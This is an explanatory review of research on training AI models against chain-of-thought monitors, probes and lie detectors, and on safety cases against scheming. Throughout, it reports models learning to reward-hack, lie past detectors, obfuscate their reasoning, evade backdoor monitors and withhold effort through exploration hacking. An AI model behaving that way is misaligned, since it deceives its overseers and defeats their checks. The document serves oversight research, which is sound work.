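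The developer also has milder options, such as repairing the faulty task that made cheating possible, or dropping the bad attempts from the training data without penalising them. Another is inoculation prompting, in which the developer explicitly asks for the bad behaviour in the training prompts, so that the model associates it with the request and is less likely to adopt it as a habit. The post calls this "a little sketchy" because it invites more misbehaviour during training, but it needs no detector, so every detector remains unused.

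Safety measures that avoid a direct penalty can still fail. The post cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which the developer let a model learn freely, filtered the reward hacks out of a set of its attempts, and trained another model on the rest. The second model still showed reward hacking and misalignment.

A commenter also objected to using deliberative alignment, because it trains the model on examples of reasoning. The commenter feared that developers would train on the chain of thought to fix everyday product faults, and then be unable to read it when a model was scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The post favors training away careless work and reward hacking more than training away scheming. It says developers should probably not deploy a model they catch scheming.

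### Finding out whether the base rate rose

Targeted teaching may well raise the base rate of aligned models by more than a penalty would, but the developer will have difficulty finding out whether it has. If training has taught every model to pass the test, the pass rate will be 100 per cent whether 10 or 90 per cent of the models are aligned.

A second test would help if it had not been used in training. Suppose it is as accurate as MacDermott's, passing 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. It would pass 18 per cent of all models if 10 per cent were aligned, 50 per cent if half were, and 82 per cent if 90 per cent were. These pass rates are far enough apart to distinguish a real improvement in alignment from misalignment that training has merely hidden. But each training run gives only one pass or fail, so a developer would need quite a few runs to estimate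 the rate.

The formal reply suggests using good tests on throwaway runs to learn which training ideas work before the run that matters. Cheap runs would make the estimate affordable, but they would usually involve smaller models. By the reply's own argument about timing, a test can work on a weak model and fail on a strong one, so a high pass rate among small models might reveal little about the large one.

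Supporters of training on many diverse measures say that it is more likely to produce good behaviour than hidden misbehaviour. A commenter on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* objected that a held-out test is how anyone would find out whether they are right. The reply was that developers can also judge which outcome is more likely by thinking through the training set-up, and that parents don't often avoid teaching their children to behave well in some situations just to have a way of checking the rest of their upbringing. The reply also acknowledged that the analogy is not clean and that people's intuitions about training runs are generally poor.

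The analogy is weaker still because parents see their children in thousands of situations they never prepared them for, which serve as unplanned held-out tests. A developer who has trained on every available measure has no such tests. The formula gives the size of improvement that would justify giving up a test, but the developer needs another test to see whether the improvement happened.

### Evidence about how a model was trained

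Perhaps a developer could estimate the base rate by studying the training method instead of the finished model. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, sketch an argument of this type. They split the risk from a scheming model into three factors:

P(unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(outcome | will scheme)

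The approach called "alignment via training" is an attempt to show that the middle factor is small. Researchers first guess which properties of a training process lead to scheming. They then train models with and without those properties, ideally in settings where scheming is easy to spot, and look for signs of it, which might include reward hacking or certain patterns in the activations. Finally, they train the real model using a process without the properties that produced those signs.

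One existing argument of this type is that a model that cares only about very short-term goals has less reason to scheme, so evidence that a training process produces such models is some evidence against scheming. The developer could make this argument without testing the final model for scheming, and so could not spoil the argument by training the model against such a test.

Balesni and colleagues list three assumptions behind this argument. Researchers must have examined a large fraction of the properties that could plausibly cause scheming. In at least some of their experiments, the absence of warning signs must mean that scheming is unlikely. And the results must carry over from the experiments to the real training process. If the experimental models had trained against the detectors that supply the warning signs, the absence of warnings would be little evidence that scheming is unlikely,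 which would undermine the second assumption. The third is probably harder to meet, since the experiments would use weak models, chosen because they are bad at hiding things.

Balesni and colleagues wrote that a safety case could not at the time rest mainly on evidence of alignment, because there was little agreement on how to argue from alignment or whether a strong argument of that kind was possible. They would use arguments from alignment to support a case that rests on what a model is unable to do, or on outside controls that stop it from causing harm.

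### The debate argument

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) try to support the training process with a proof. Debate is a training method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a human judge decides which is right, and that decision determines their rewards. If each system can expose the other's errors, the judge may be able to reward correct answers to questions that no human could settle alone.

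Pfau (2025) placed the same work between two other approaches in a talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*. Developers usually test a model on examples, but they can't cover every case in advance. They could instead try to prove that a particular model always meets its specification, which Pfau thinks would be very hard. He hopes to prove that any model that has fully learned a certain game is safe, and then to gather evidence that training has produced such a model.

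The sketch is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre. To argue that this setup is safe, the developer would have to defend four claims.

One claim is that the debate game rewards honesty, which here means giving correct answers. The game is in equilibrium when neither player could do better by changing its own policy. The developer must show that in any state close enough to equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases. Buhl and colleagues imagine a huge computation that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge assess each line of debate. They assume that it would mostly reach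 the truth. Running it would take far too much computing power, so the debaters follow a single line through the tree of arguments, and a proof must show that good players reach nearly the same answers as the full computation.

The best-known threat to that proof is the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find with the computing power available. Under older rules, a dishonest debater could use such arguments to force a draw. Buhl and colleagues rely on a newer version, prover-estimator debate, in which one player breaks a conclusion into smaller claims and the other assigns a probability to each. They believe obfuscated arguments lose under these rules, provided small changes in the probabilities don't alter the overall answer. When that condition fails, the method gives no answer, which is safe but of little use.

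Debate could also mislead without any hidden flaw. A debater might use a word in different senses in two small claims, so that each claim holds up but the conclusion doesn't follow. Some debate rules punish this, but those of prover-estimator debate don't. Judges may also have systematic biases. Experiments partly support the method. Buhl and colleagues report that debate has improved accuracy when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but that this improvement had not carried over to settings where they had little or no such advantage.

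Most of the evidence for the claim about honesty can come from outside the training loop, from proofs and trials with human judges. The judge is an exception. Asking people to settle every debate would take too long, so the sketch uses a model that simulates their judgements, and the developer needs evidence that this model is accurate and isn't colluding with the system it judges.

The developer must also show that training has brought the system close to equilibrium, and this evidence has to come from the training process itself. One sign is that further training adds little reward. The developer wants the system to pursue the reward as hard as possible, because the proof applies only to systems that play the game nearly as well as they can. With most safety tests, by contrast, a high score after heavy training is suspicious.

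A model can prevent this by exploration hacking, which means avoiding high-reward strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, a debater might never use a devastating counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. The reward would then level off just as it would if the model had run out of improvements, so the levelling-off has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and barely helps to distinguish the two cases.

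Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. They suggest several ways to get this evidence. The developer could freeze one debater and continue training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward doesn't fall much, they would take that as evidence that it wasn't exploration hacking. The developer could also sample many answers from a trusted model and pick the best, to estimate how much reward more exploration should have found. They strongly expect that a solution will need new methods for reading a model's internals, and they say nobody knows yet how to get a robust guarantee.

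This is still easier than proving that a model has no hidden goals, because it concerns performance on a clearly defined game. But independent evidence is still needed. If the guarantee relies on a reading of the model's internals, training against that reading could make it unreliable, as it could with any other probe. And if the game rewards the wrong answers, more exploration may not help.

The next claim is that the system stays honest in deployment. A model might behave well during training and change its behaviour once it believes training is over. Buhl and colleagues address this by continuing to train the model throughout deployment. The systems debate the agent's answers and actions while it works, and the developer regularly retrains it on the results. The evidence needed is fairly ordinary, such as records showing that updates happen often enough and reach every copy of the model.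 But the evidence of safety in use then comes from the same reward that shapes the model, so any systematic error in the judge continues into deployment.

Finally, the developer must show that the remaining errors can't do unacceptable harm. Buhl and colleagues treat each error as if a malicious system had chosen it. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a session and 1 per cent of them are bad. The expected 100 bad actions are far too few if sabotaging a paper takes at least 500 coordinated ones, but the argument fails if it takes only 50. Bad actions can be counted separately for each session only if the resets work and the agent can't coordinate with its later copies.

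They also give a continuous version of this claim. Let ρ be the most damage that one decision can do, k the number of decisions between one retraining and the next, ε′ the error rate at equilibrium and T the total number of decisions. The total loss compared with an aligned system then grows no faster than a constant multiple of

ρk√T + ρε′T

The first term, divided by T, shrinks as the system makes more decisions, because retraining corrects drift. The second stays at ρε′ per decision no matter how long training continues, so frequent retraining can't make up for a game that rewards some wrong answers. Neither term is reassuring if a single decision can cause a catastrophe.

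Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques, and that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't meet its condition of low stakes. With such a system, the first serious error might come before any chance to retrain, and the developer would need other evidence that the model's good behavior didn't depend on its still being in training.

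## What happens when models are trained against a monitor

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., OpenAI, March 2025) reports the best-known early experiment on this question. The researchers trained a language model on coding tasks where it could pass the tests without writing the required program. A monitor read the model's chain of thought and cut the reward when it found signs of cheating. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning.

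Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz would have predicted roughly this. But Josh Levy, commenting on the work, pointed out that the monitor saw only the model's reasoning, not its actions, such as edits to the code. Baker and colleagues did this on purpose, to study pressure on the chain of thought by itself, and acknowledged that a monitor would more naturally see everything. Levy argued that the design made obfuscation the easiest response, because the model could change its reasoning and still cheat in the same way. If the monitor had also seen the actions, solving the task honestly might have been easier than disguising the cheat in both its reasoning and its actions.

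The same post describes an Anthropic experiment that partly supports him. Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to slip backdoors (hidden security flaws) into code without alerting a monitor. One monitor read only the finished code, and another read both the code and the reasoning. The model learned to use its reasoning to get backdoors past either monitor alone, but its reasoning no longer helped when it faced both at once. However, the second monitor already had the full view that Levy wanted, and the model still learned to evade it. The experiment also couldn't test his main idea, that a better-placed monitor would make honesty the easier option, because the researchers rewarded backdoors, so the model had no honest way to do well.

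### Lie detectors and the payoff from lying

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, gave a model the option to answer honestly and varied the conditions. They built a set of 65,000 examples, each with background information for a chatbot, a user's question about that information, and two answers, one true and one that the background contradicts. In one example, an app's log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

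The experiment simulates a company with two kinds of rater. Cheap raters prefer a lie to the truth unless someone alerts them, while expensive raters recognise lies. A lie detector, a probe trained on 5 per cent of the examples, selects which answers the expensive raters see. A truthful answer scores 1, a lie the detector misses scores 2, and a lie it catches scores −1.

Suppose the detector catches a share *t* of lies, and the model can't tell which ones. The average value of a lie is then

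2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*

Telling the truth is worth more whenever *t* is above one third, so even a mediocre detector should make honesty pay.

In practice, the detector had to be much better than that. Cundy and Gleave first used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from how their scores compare. When the detector caught fewer than about 70 per cent of lies, the trained models lied in more than 85 per cent of their answers. Nearly all these lies got past the detector used in training, which suggests that the models had learned what kind of lie it would miss. The formula above no longer applies once that happens, because *t* falls towards zero for the lies the model actually tells.

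The turning point isn't precise. The main text gives 70 per cent in one place and 75 in another, and an appendix gives about 60. The appendix also reports that the turning point rose to about 75 per cent with a stronger reward model, the system that learns raters' preferences and scores answers during GRPO. That shift probably matters more than the exact figures. A stronger reward model needs fewer examples to learn what the detector misses, so the same detector becomes less adequate as the rest of the training system improves.

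The training algorithm and the strength of the KL penalty also changed the outcome. DPO learns from a fixed set of paired answers and never tries new ones, so it gets little information about the detector's mistakes. Models trained with DPO lied less than 25 per cent of the time with detectors of realistic quality. The KL penalty discourages a model from drifting away from a reference model, which here was mostly honest. When the detector caught about 68 per cent of lies, GRPO with a weak KL penalty produced undetected lies about 90 per cent of the time, and a strong penalty brought lying down towards zero. When the detector caught 91 per cent, the strength of the penalty mattered much less.

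"Honest" is a relative term in these results. The original model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, already lied on 22 per cent of the questions, typically when the background said someone was forcing it to lie or when the lie was trivial. A rate just under 25 per cent is no improvement on that, although one of the DPO models got down to 15 per cent and one of the GRPO models to 8. The detector also read each answer through a frozen copy of the original model, so training could change what the new model wrote but could not evade the detector by changing the new model's activations. Testing Nanda's worry about models becoming harder to probe would therefore take a different experiment.

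### When the reward and the monitor conflict

In *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), Taufeeque and colleagues trained models in a coding environment where they learn to hardcode the expected test answers, and penalised them using deception probes built from unrelated data. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports that some models changed their activations so that the probe stopped responding, while others changed what they wrote. When the KL penalty and the probe penalty were both strong enough, models became honest instead.

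More pressure from a monitor could produce less obfuscation. One explanation is that when the penalty is small, cheating still earns a net reward even if the monitor catches it, so the model has little reason to learn the honest solution.

Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to predict such outcomes before training, in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* (2026). They divide the reward into a part that depends on the final output and a part that depends on the chain of thought. The parts are in conflict when the highest-scoring output comes from reasoning that the chain-of-thought part penalises. They are aligned when high-scoring outputs and high-scoring reasoning go together, and orthogonal when neither affects the other. Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that conflicting rewards would reduce monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what it reads,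 while orthogonal rewards would leave it unchanged and aligned rewards would improve it. In their experiments, conflicting rewards did reduce monitorability and were also difficult to optimise.

Baker and colleagues' set-up seems to be a case of conflict, because the tests rewarded cheating while the monitor punished the reasoning behind it. Rewarding a model for legible reasoning is probably close to orthogonal, as the post suggests. If this framework is right, Mowshowitz's ban on training on the chain of thought is broader than necessary.

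The framework is harder to apply when nobody has noticed the loophole. A penalty for suspicious reasoning conflicts with the output reward when cheating earns that reward. If the developer repairs the tests so that cheating fails, the conflict disappears. A developer who doesn't know about the loophole may wrongly classify the rewards as aligned.

### Six runs with the same reading

Outcomes varied with the conditions in the studies above, but *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) reports very different outcomes even under fixed conditions. Zhou and Tao trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 400 short Python problems, each with one visible test and two hidden ones. Only the visible test counted towards the reward. They call an attempt a hack if it passes the visible test and fails a hidden one. In a run with no monitor, 98 per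 cent of the final attempts were hacks and none passed every test.

The researchers tested four monitors on 256 saved attempts, half of them hacks, before using any in training. They measured AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen hack a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate attempt. Guessing gives 0.5. A probe (0.775) and two monitors based on partial reasoning (0.751 and 0.732) passed the check. A language model acting as judge scored 0.505 and was not used in training.

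The two monitors based on partial reasoning cut the chain of thought short, make the model answer immediately, and compare this with the answer it eventually gave. A model that plans to return a stored value can often give the same answer from the start, so early agreement is suspicious. One monitor makes five cuts and combines the results, and the other makes a single cut a quarter of the way through. The penalty compares each attempt with the others in a group of eight at the same problem:

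training reward = task reward − max(*z*, 0), where *z* = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Zhou and Tao trained three models against each monitor, changing only the random seed.

| Monitor used in training | Seed | Median monitor score at the end | Hacks | Passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cuts | 0 | 0 | 16% | 42% |
| Five cuts | 1 | 0 | 94% | 1% |
| Five cuts | 2 | 0 | 88% | 3% |
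| One cut | 0 | 0 | 93% | 1% |
| One cut | 1 | 0 | 13% | 30% |
| One cut | 2 | 0 | 9% | 34% |

A median of zero appeared in all three runs with little hacking and all three with a lot, so in this small sample its likelihood ratio is 1. The average scores are no more helpful. With five cuts, they were between 0.014 and 0.019 in every run. With one cut, the run with a lot of hacking averaged 0.020 and the other two averaged 0.127 and 0.154, so a developer who kept the model with the lowest score would have kept the one that hacked the most. In the runs with a lot of hacking, the models found ways to satisfy the measurement while still cheating.

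Zhou and Tao give a reason not to draw strong conclusions from the zeros. The penalty applies only to attempts that score above their group's average, so it keeps pushing scores down instead of stopping at a set level. A different penalty might have left the score more informative.

The counts of hacks may also include some genuine attempts that had bugs. In the five-cut run with 88 per cent, 86 of the 113 hacks were not stored answers, and Zhou and Tao could not say what they were. The runs at 93 and 94 per cent consisted almost entirely of stored answers, so the contrast with the better runs doesn't depend on the 88 per cent run.

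The better runs might also have gone wrong if training had continued past 120 steps. One of the five-cut runs began hacking heavily only at step 96. Zhou and Tao also discarded an earlier one-cut run that collapsed into useless output, and repeated it with the same seed. Three runs per monitor are enough to show that both outcomes can occur with the same reading, but too few to show how often each occurs or which monitor is better.

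The probe failed for a different reason: in training, it read the model's activations at a different point than in the offline check. In the offline check, it read them at the end of the model's code. In training, the software first added a short exchange asking whether the model had been truthful, and the probe read the activations after that, where its score was always close to zero. All three runs ended with 95 to 97 per cent hacks and a probe score of about one billionth, but the score had been that low since the first training step, so it doesn't show that the models learned to evade the probe. The runs were close to having no monitor, and they provide no evidence about how a working probe would do. A developer who looked only at the scores would have seen no sign of hacking in any of the three runs.

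### Why accuracy before training predicts so little

Wong and Engels, working with Nanda, studied what makes a monitor remain effective during training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, ten times under each condition, using different seeds. In their main environment, the model could get full marks on programming problems by replacing the function that ran the tests. The model wrote no chain of thought, and the monitors worked on the answer itself, so Levy's objection doesn't apply.

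The monitors were a probe and language model judges, each of which subtracted from the reward when it flagged an answer. In most runs, the model still ended up hacking. Accuracy before training poorly predicted which monitors would do better. The judges Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 had correctly classified 86 and 85 per cent of a sample, respectively. Models trained against GLM 5.1, the more capable judge, solved 19.4 per cent of the test problems, compared with 12.7 per cent for those trained against Qwen3 235B.

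Wong and Engels then built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels, so the monitors' mistakes had no pattern for the model to learn. Those with 90 and 70 per cent accuracy matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at suppressing hacking and at improving the model's ability to solve problems.

The rewards help to explain this. Code that compiles earns 0.5, passing the tests earns another 3, and an answer that the monitor flags loses 3. Around the time hacking emerges, the model solves about 35 per cent of the problems it honestly attempts. With a random-error monitor that is right 90 per cent of the time, the average rewards are

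hacking: 0.5 + 3 − (0.9 × 3) = 0.8

trying: 0.5 + (0.35 × 3) − (0.1 × 3) = 1.25

Trying to solve the task gets more reward than hacking, and the model can't change this by finding a better kind of hack. The first row of the next table gives these two figures from Wong and Engels. The other rows use the same calculation with the catch rates and false alarm rates that their other monitors had before training.

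| Monitor | Hacks caught | False alarms | Average reward for hacking | Average reward for trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 235B judge, 86% accurate | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe, 76% accurate | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

These calculations suggest that part of the 90 per cent monitor's advantage is unrelated to random errors. The judge is almost as accurate, but Wong and Engels set its threshold to avoid false alarms, so it misses a third of the hacks. Under this judge, hacking gets about as much reward as trying to solve the task, before the model has learned anything about the judge's weaknesses. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it weights missed hacks and false alarms equally.

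The comparison with the 70 per cent monitor is better evidence that random errors matter. In theory, this monitor makes hacking much more attractive than the judge does, yet it did at least as well in training. It stayed 70 per cent accurate, whereas the judge's accuracy fell by 43 per cent in the first three runs against it, as the model learned to write answers that the judge misjudged. Still, this result doesn't justify using a 70 per cent monitor, since it beat a standard that most of the real monitors' runs had failed to meet.

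The sums also show why the difficulty of the task matters. If a random-error monitor misses hacks as often as it raises false alarms, and the model solves a share *s* of the problems it tries, trying pays better once the monitor's accuracy is above

1 − *s*/2

A model that solves 20 per cent of its problems needs a monitor that is more than 90 per cent accurate. If it solves 50 per cent, 75 per cent accuracy is enough. Wong and Engels did find less hacking on easier problems, with and without monitors. Without a monitor, all the runs on their hardest set of problems ended in hacking, compared with 60 per cent on the easiest. The formula can't explain this difference, because an unmonitored hack always gets at least as much reward as an honest attempt. They attribute it to easier problems producing more correct answers early on, which are rewarded and so hold back the hacking.

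### How hard to push

If hacking still earns more reward under a weak penalty, a developer might increase the penalty. Wong and Engels found that heavier or more frequent penalties suppressed hacking, while light ones had almost no effect. But the more the probe's penalty dominated the reward, the more the model's activations shifted to lower the probe's score. When they doubled the penalty and made it proportional to that score, the model in 40 per cent of runs stopped trying to solve the problems and produced worthless answers that the probe didn't flag.

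They also tried dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. With a probe, this prevented the shift in activations, presumably because the model no longer gained anything by lowering the probe's score. It didn't prevent hacking, since the model could still exploit mistakes the probe had made from the start. Dropping every true hack, using perfect labels, still failed to prevent hacking in four runs out of ten. Some answers replaced the test function but didn't count as hacks, for instance because they also solved the problem. These answers stayed in the training data and continued to reinforce replacing the test function.

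In their other two environments, Wong and Engels combined several of these lessons. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more hacks, replaced some hard tasks with easier ones, used a more capable judge, and used the probes to drop answers instead of penalising them. One environment rewarded a medical chatbot partly for agreeing with patients' mistaken guesses. The original probe had made no difference to this agreement, but with the changes, both the probe and the judge reduced it by more than 20 percentage points, to about the level of models trained without the faulty reward.

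The other environment gave too much credit for detail in short biographies, so models learned to invent facts. The improved judge reduced the share of biographies that counted as hacks by 86 percentage points, and the improved probe by only 9. That probe caught 68 per cent of the hacks in the data used to build it, but only about 30 per cent of those that appeared during the model's training. Even with the improved judge, the reference text supported just 32 per cent of the biographies' claims, compared with 49 per cent when the reward didn't favour detail.

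### What a quiet monitor can mean

A monitor's alarms can also stop when the model has neither become honest nor learned to hide its hacking. In one of Wong and Engels's runs, the model never hacked, but a very sensitive probe falsely flagged about 60 per cent of its answers at the start. By the end of training the probe flagged almost nothing, because the model's activations had gradually shifted away from whatever had triggered the probe.

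Training against a monitor can also produce honest behaviour while damaging the monitor. Wong and Engels built another probe from the answers of three models that had learned to hack. Training against it kept hacking low in seven runs with new seeds, but the activations shifted about as much as they had in runs where an ordinary probe failed. This is the trade-off between a higher base rate of honest behaviour and a lower likelihood ratio for the probe, and we can't separate the two effects from the probe's reading.

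A monitor's raw scores sometimes contain more information than its alarms. One of Cundy and Gleave's models lied in 93 per cent of its answers, and almost all of those lies scored just low enough to avoid detection. Many still scored well above typical truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms. But Cundy and Gleave knew that the model was lying because another language model had compared its answers with the background information. Zhou and Tao used hidden tests for this, and Wong and Engels used true labels. In all three studies, the researchers needed a measure of behaviour other than the monitor's scores to tell which outcome training had produced.

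### From small models to frontier training

The results give little reason for confidence that models trained against a monitor will learn to behave, though they don't support predicting that models will always learn to hide misbehaviour. Honest behaviour is more likely when the model can often succeed honestly, when the monitor catches most misbehaviour and its mistakes are hard to learn, and when training keeps the model close to one that was already honest. The next question is how often these conditions hold when developers train the most capable models.

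Some of these conditions will probably become harder to meet. Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models use increasingly weak KL penalties, and that a larger model should need fewer examples to find a detector's mistakes. DPO did well because it explores very little, but exploration is a large part of why developers use reinforcement learning. Developers also have a reason to train on difficult tasks, where the model often fails and so has more to gain from cheating.

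Scale might help in other ways. The AUROC of Cundy and Gleave's detector rose from 0.981 on a 1-billion-parameter model to 0.995 on a 70-billion-parameter model. But they didn't train the largest model against the detector, and they found no clear trend in lying among models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. A more capable model can also solve more problems honestly, and Wong and Engels found that more capable judges held up better. It's hard to say which of these changes would matter most, because both the model and the monitor improve with scale.

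*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that the encouraging results are relevant to frontier training, partly because most of them come from frontier models in realistic coding environments. That description fits the Anthropic backdoor experiment, but Cundy and Gleave used an 8-billion-parameter model that answered questions about a few lines of text. Wong and Engels used a model half that size and warn that larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways.

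The narrowness of the tasks may be a bigger problem than the size of the models. Each of these experiments had a known kind of misbehaviour and a way to label it, so the researchers could measure how much their monitors caught. A frontier developer can do the same for known cheats, but fixing the task would often be better, and Wong and Engels say that monitoring is no substitute for designing training environments carefully. For undiscovered cheats, the developer doesn't know the catch rate, and so can't work out whether a model would get more reward by being honest than by cheating.

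## How safety evidence is altered without direct training on it

A developer who can't tell how many hacks a monitor will catch has good reason to leave it out of the reward. But leaving it out may not keep it informative, just as withholding the second test from Manheim and Garrabrant's pupils did not protect that test from the coaching. The checks developers hold in reserve mostly rely on a model's chain of thought, its activations or its behaviour in invented scenarios, and ordinary training changes all of these.

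### When only the answer earns a reward

Training that scores only a model's answers also changes the reasoning that comes before them. In the kind of reinforcement learning that Yan and Hewitt (2026) use in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, the model makes several attempts at each task, and each attempt moves the weights in the direction

(reward − group average) × Σ ∇ log P(token)

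The sum covers every token (a word or part of a word) in the chain of thought and the answer, and ∇ log P(token) is the direction that makes that token more likely. So when an answer scores above average, training reinforces every token of the reasoning that led to it, even though nobody scored the reasoning.

Researchers call this effect spillover. Drori and colleagues described it in *Output supervision can obfuscate the chain of thought* (2025). In Yan and Hewitt's summary, reasoning can become harder to monitor simply because the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded answer. Hadida and colleagues (2026) extended the finding to tasks the model had not trained on.

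Yan and Hewitt studied what happens when the reward is also wrong. They trained three open-weight models on three tasks, each with one reward that matched the instructions and another that contradicted them. In the first task, the prompt asked for an answer within a word limit, and the flawed reward was higher for answers that exceeded it. In the second, the model compared two answers that people had liked equally, and the flawed reward was higher when the model chose the one from Google's Gemini. The third was a programming task in which the flawed reward was higher for code that passed only some of the tests.

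By the end, models with the flawed rewards hacked in 87 per cent of their attempts on average, compared with 5 per cent for the others. A monitor that read the prompt and the chain of thought flagged 18 per cent of the hacks. Even if it had never flagged an honest attempt, honest attempts would have been only about 1.2 times (1/0.82) as likely as hacks to go unflagged.

The models mostly kept reasoning about the task in the prompt. Some planned to stay within the word limit and then wrote three times as much. In some programming runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". In others, the model still drafted its solution, so the monitor could find the bug in the draft. Yan and Hewitt call this degradation, although monitorability was low throughout training. The behaviour changed most, and there was little sign of this in the reasoning.

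The monitor never saw the answers, which recalls Levy's objection to Baker and colleagues' design. Anyone who had seen them could have caught the first hack by counting words. The programming reward is also stranger than most real mistakes, because it gave no reward for a fully correct program. A faulty set of tests usually rewards correct programs too, so the model can score well without cheating. Yan and Hewitt did try a milder version of the length task, with no word limit in the prompt. Monitorability was still low on average, but it rose for one of the three models, which listed so many topics to cover that the monitor could predict a long answer.

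These results seem to conflict with Kaufmann and colleagues' prediction that monitorability should survive when the reasoning itself is not given a conflicting reward. But the related post *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain-of-Thought* starts from difficult problems, where the chain of thought tends to contain all the critical steps. A model can exceed a word limit or prefer Gemini without needing to write down any steps. Perhaps spillover is worst for misbehaviour that needs little thought, in which case monitors would still catch elaborate plans.

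Yan and Hewitt also propose a remedy. After a training run, they give another language model some of the attempts with their rewards and ask it to describe what the reward favours. They then train a new model with that description in half of the prompts, and teach it to reason the same way when the description is absent. The share of hacks that the monitor flagged rose from 18 to 85 per cent, though false alarms also increased. The new models still hacked in 79 per cent of attempts. The description may therefore be more useful than the models, because a developer who reads that the reward "favors the response authored by Gemini" can fix the reward.

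### Grading the reasoning by accident

Developers also put checks into training by mistake. In May 2026, Carroll and colleagues at OpenAI disclosed that graders (language models whose scores help set the reward) could read the chain of thought in some of the reinforcement learning for recent models. OpenAI found the error when it built a system to detect this kind of exposure and ran it on past training.

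Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, saw an early draft and published an outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The review reports that the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The accidental grading also affected GPT-5.4 Instant.

OpenAI looked for damage by comparing the graders' scores with and without access to the reasoning, and found no easily measurable difference. It also tracked a monitorability score, using the kind of test it had introduced in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), and the score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

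Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. The reviewer judged that the investigation removed 80 per cent of the concern the news would otherwise have added about deploying these models. The remaining concern is about effects too small for OpenAI's tests to detect. For example, two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree 3 per cent of the time because their prompts differ slightly. If so, the comparison could not rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1 per cent of the scores.

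The review gives an example of how a small effect could matter. Suppose a model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts, and the grader marks it down only in those. The affected attempts are 1.5 per cent of the total, so this would happen in about 15 attempts in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) Over the run, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goals while still having them. The monitorability score would stay flat either way, so it would be almost no evidence about this harm. The reviewer thought such suppression plausible but unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 3 per cent.

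Even a proportion as small as fifteen in a million could matter, depending on the size of the training run, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. The reviewer guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. In that case, a grader that responded to the reasoning 1 per cent of the time could have influenced training on up to 1.5 billion of those tokens.

OpenAI also partly answered this with several experiments on how much grading of the chain of thought it takes to change the reasoning. All but one exposed more samples to grading than the training of any affected released model had. The amounts of training tested did not change the measured properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. The reviewer found this compelling for those properties, but doubted that rare remarks about misaligned goals would respond to training at the same rate.

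Even in the bad case, a model that set out to do damage would probably reveal that intent in its reasoning, but the developer would have lost earlier and weaker evidence, such as occasional remarks suggesting that something is wrong with the model's goals.

Anthropic had made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses an error that Anthropic disclosed in April in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). The error exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed under 0.01 per cent of Opus 4.6's reasoning, mostly near the end of training.

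The larger error should have been easy to find. Redwood suggests checking 100 random samples of what the reward function receives. If 8 per cent of samples were exposed, the chance of missing them all would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. If only 0.01 per cent were exposed, the same audit would miss the problem 99 times out of 100, although the exposure might still matter if it came at an influential stage of training.

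In that post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its chain of thought free of such pressure. OpenAI made its own disclosure the following month. Outsiders evidently can't tell from a model's reasoning whether its developer has graded that reasoning, and for a while the developers couldn't tell either.

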